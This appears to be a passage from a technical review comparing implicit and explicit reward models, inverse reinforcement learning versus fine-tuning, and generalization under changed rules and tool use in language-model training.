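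The disadvantage of implicit rewards depends on how the data change. With larger sets of ordinary comparisons, implicit rewards again did worse on paraphrased and translated answers. But when Razin and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well as or better than separate reward models. Lin and colleagues' tests on new data cover several kinds of change, so their averages don't show that a separate reward model is better on every new subject.

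Newer benchmarks show similar differences, but their comparisons are less controlled. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, a DPO model's implicit reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. The separate reward models in the same comparison scored between 61.9% and 70.0%, but they differ from the DPO model in more than the form of the reward. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares variants of DPO on two datasets not used in training and finds that some changes to the training objective reduce the implicit reward's accuracy more than others.

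### Rewards from written answers

Comparisons cost extra effort to collect, while developers already have many written answers. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to such answers and compared it with supervised fine-tuning. For the main method, they rewrote an existing algorithm, IQLearn, so that it minimizes

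$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \eta\,\big\{V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \beta V(s')\big\}^2\Big]$$

over the written tokens. The first term is the cloning loss. The expression in braces is the reward that the policy and value function imply, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, so the second term penalizes large rewards. It also links each token to the value of the text that follows. With $\eta = 0$, the method is ordinary fine-tuning.

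On summarization, translation and school mathematics, IRL performed as well as fine-tuning or slightly better and produced more varied answers. The gains were larger with longer answers and smaller datasets, which fits the idea that cloning errors compound. Letting the model generate its own text during training made the answers even more varied but hardly improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the fixed dynamics of text generation, where a model can only append tokens and so can't practice undoing its mistakes.

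They also checked whether the inferred rewards measured quality. For summaries, the rank correlation between the reward and standard quality scores was between 0.41 and 0.65. For mathematics it was only 0.17, perhaps because the mathematics score depends solely on the final number. Rewards from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations near zero. These results are encouraging, but the check did not involve training a new policy on the rewards, the step at which McKinney and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail.

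The case for IRL over fine-tuning is sometimes overstated. Fine-tuning uses the logarithmic loss, and Foster and colleagues showed that quadratic growth of cloning errors is not inevitable with that loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless cites quadratic growth as a reason to learn a reward. Some methods that seem to go beyond cloning are also equivalent to it. For example, SPIN trains a model to favor written answers over its own, but Swamy and colleagues prove that a linear version of it makes, on average, the same updates as ordinary fine-tuning.

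IRL may have a clearer advantage when the written answers omit the reasoning behind them. Current models often write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. A clone trained only on final answers has no steps to copy, but a model trained with a reward for the final answer is free to find its own.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) takes this approach. A judge model learns to tell reference answers from the language model's own, and the only reward is the probability the judge assigns to an answer being a reference answer. The method needs neither examples of expert reasoning nor a program that checks answers. An earlier method, AIRL-S, combined an inferred reward with a correctness score and learned from reasoning that had already led to correct answers. *rePIRL* (2026) uses IRL to infer rewards for individual steps, so the model gets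 feedback before it finishes.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler option that doesn't need a judge. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to the reference answer. Each training step combines cloning of the reference answer with reinforcement learning of the reasoning that makes that answer more likely.

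### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, report a well-known comparison of how models perform when the rules change after training. In a card game, the model combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learns to give compass directions and is then tested on directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt states the new rule in both tasks. The table gives success rates under the new rules before and after further training, with navigation scored step by step.

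| Task | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues did not infer a reward, although their result resembles the advantage that structural estimation promises. A program checked each answer and supplied the correct reward, so the study can't show whether a reward inferred from people's behavior would work as well. They also did not re-optimize the policy after the rules changed. Both methods produced a fixed policy that took the new rule as an input, as the clone does with the highway time. The study compares how well two kinds of training prepare such a policy for a new rule. Chu and colleagues also started the reinforcement learning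 from a fine-tuned model, which they found necessary to stabilize the format of its answers.

Fine-tuning may have failed because the training examples contained only one rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse in the card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They then built tests in which the prompt gave a new rule but answers were scored by the old one. The fine-tuned models usually did about as well on these tests as on the original task, so they had kept their skill but were ignoring the instructions.

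The remedy was to train on records from several regimes, which also works for a clone of the driver. When each Sokoban example used different random words for the four directions, the models learned to read the instructions and could follow new ones. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with larger puzzles. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. But the written reasoning came from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the task, and the researchers kept only its correct answers, so the clone benefited indirectly from a known reward.

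Later work also suggests that the contrast depends on experimental conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning and that other studies differ in their starting models and length of training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the fine-tuning data to try to close the gap for models that handle images.

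Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the training objective instead. The fine-tuning update can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning update in which the reward for matching the written token is divided by the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 1% therefore counts 100 times as much as it would without the division. Multiplying the loss by the probability removes this weight, and doing so improved results in mathematics and programming. The "reward" here describes the training update and is not an estimate of what anyone wants.

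### When a language model uses tools

The dynamics matter again when a language model acts through tools. If it sends a command to a booking program, the next state includes the program's reply, which the model did not write. The same command can produce a different reply after a software update or in an unfamiliar program.

As *Reward Bias Substitution* notes, the implicit reward is fixed only up to potentials, so it has the same weakness as the driver's log-policy reward when the dynamics change. Suppose a model books trains with program A 88% of the time and program B otherwise, and an update then breaks program A. An engineer who re-optimizes the implicit reward with the same reference policy and penalty gets a model that still uses program A 88% of the time.

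A separate reward model could do better if it scores the finished record, including whether the booking succeeded. Re-optimizing against it would then favor program B. But the reward model might have learned to reward using program A rather than successful bookings, unless the comparisons included cases where program A failed.

Researchers have begun to infer rewards from examples of tool use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) infers a reward from several imperfect demonstrators, including in an arithmetic task where a language model must call the right tool at each step. The test compares the reward's scores for a fully correct answer and for one with a single wrong tool name. This checks whether the reward can detect a mistake with familiar tools, which is easier than guiding a model after the tools have changed. The paper also warns that inferred rewards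 can inherit the demonstrators' systematic errors.

Swamy and colleagues expect reward learning to have a larger advantage in tasks that require long plans or tools, because writing a good plan becomes harder relative to judging one. They do not test this prediction. A test that also changed the tools would have to distinguish this advantage from the effects of transfer, for example by comparing the two methods before and after the change.
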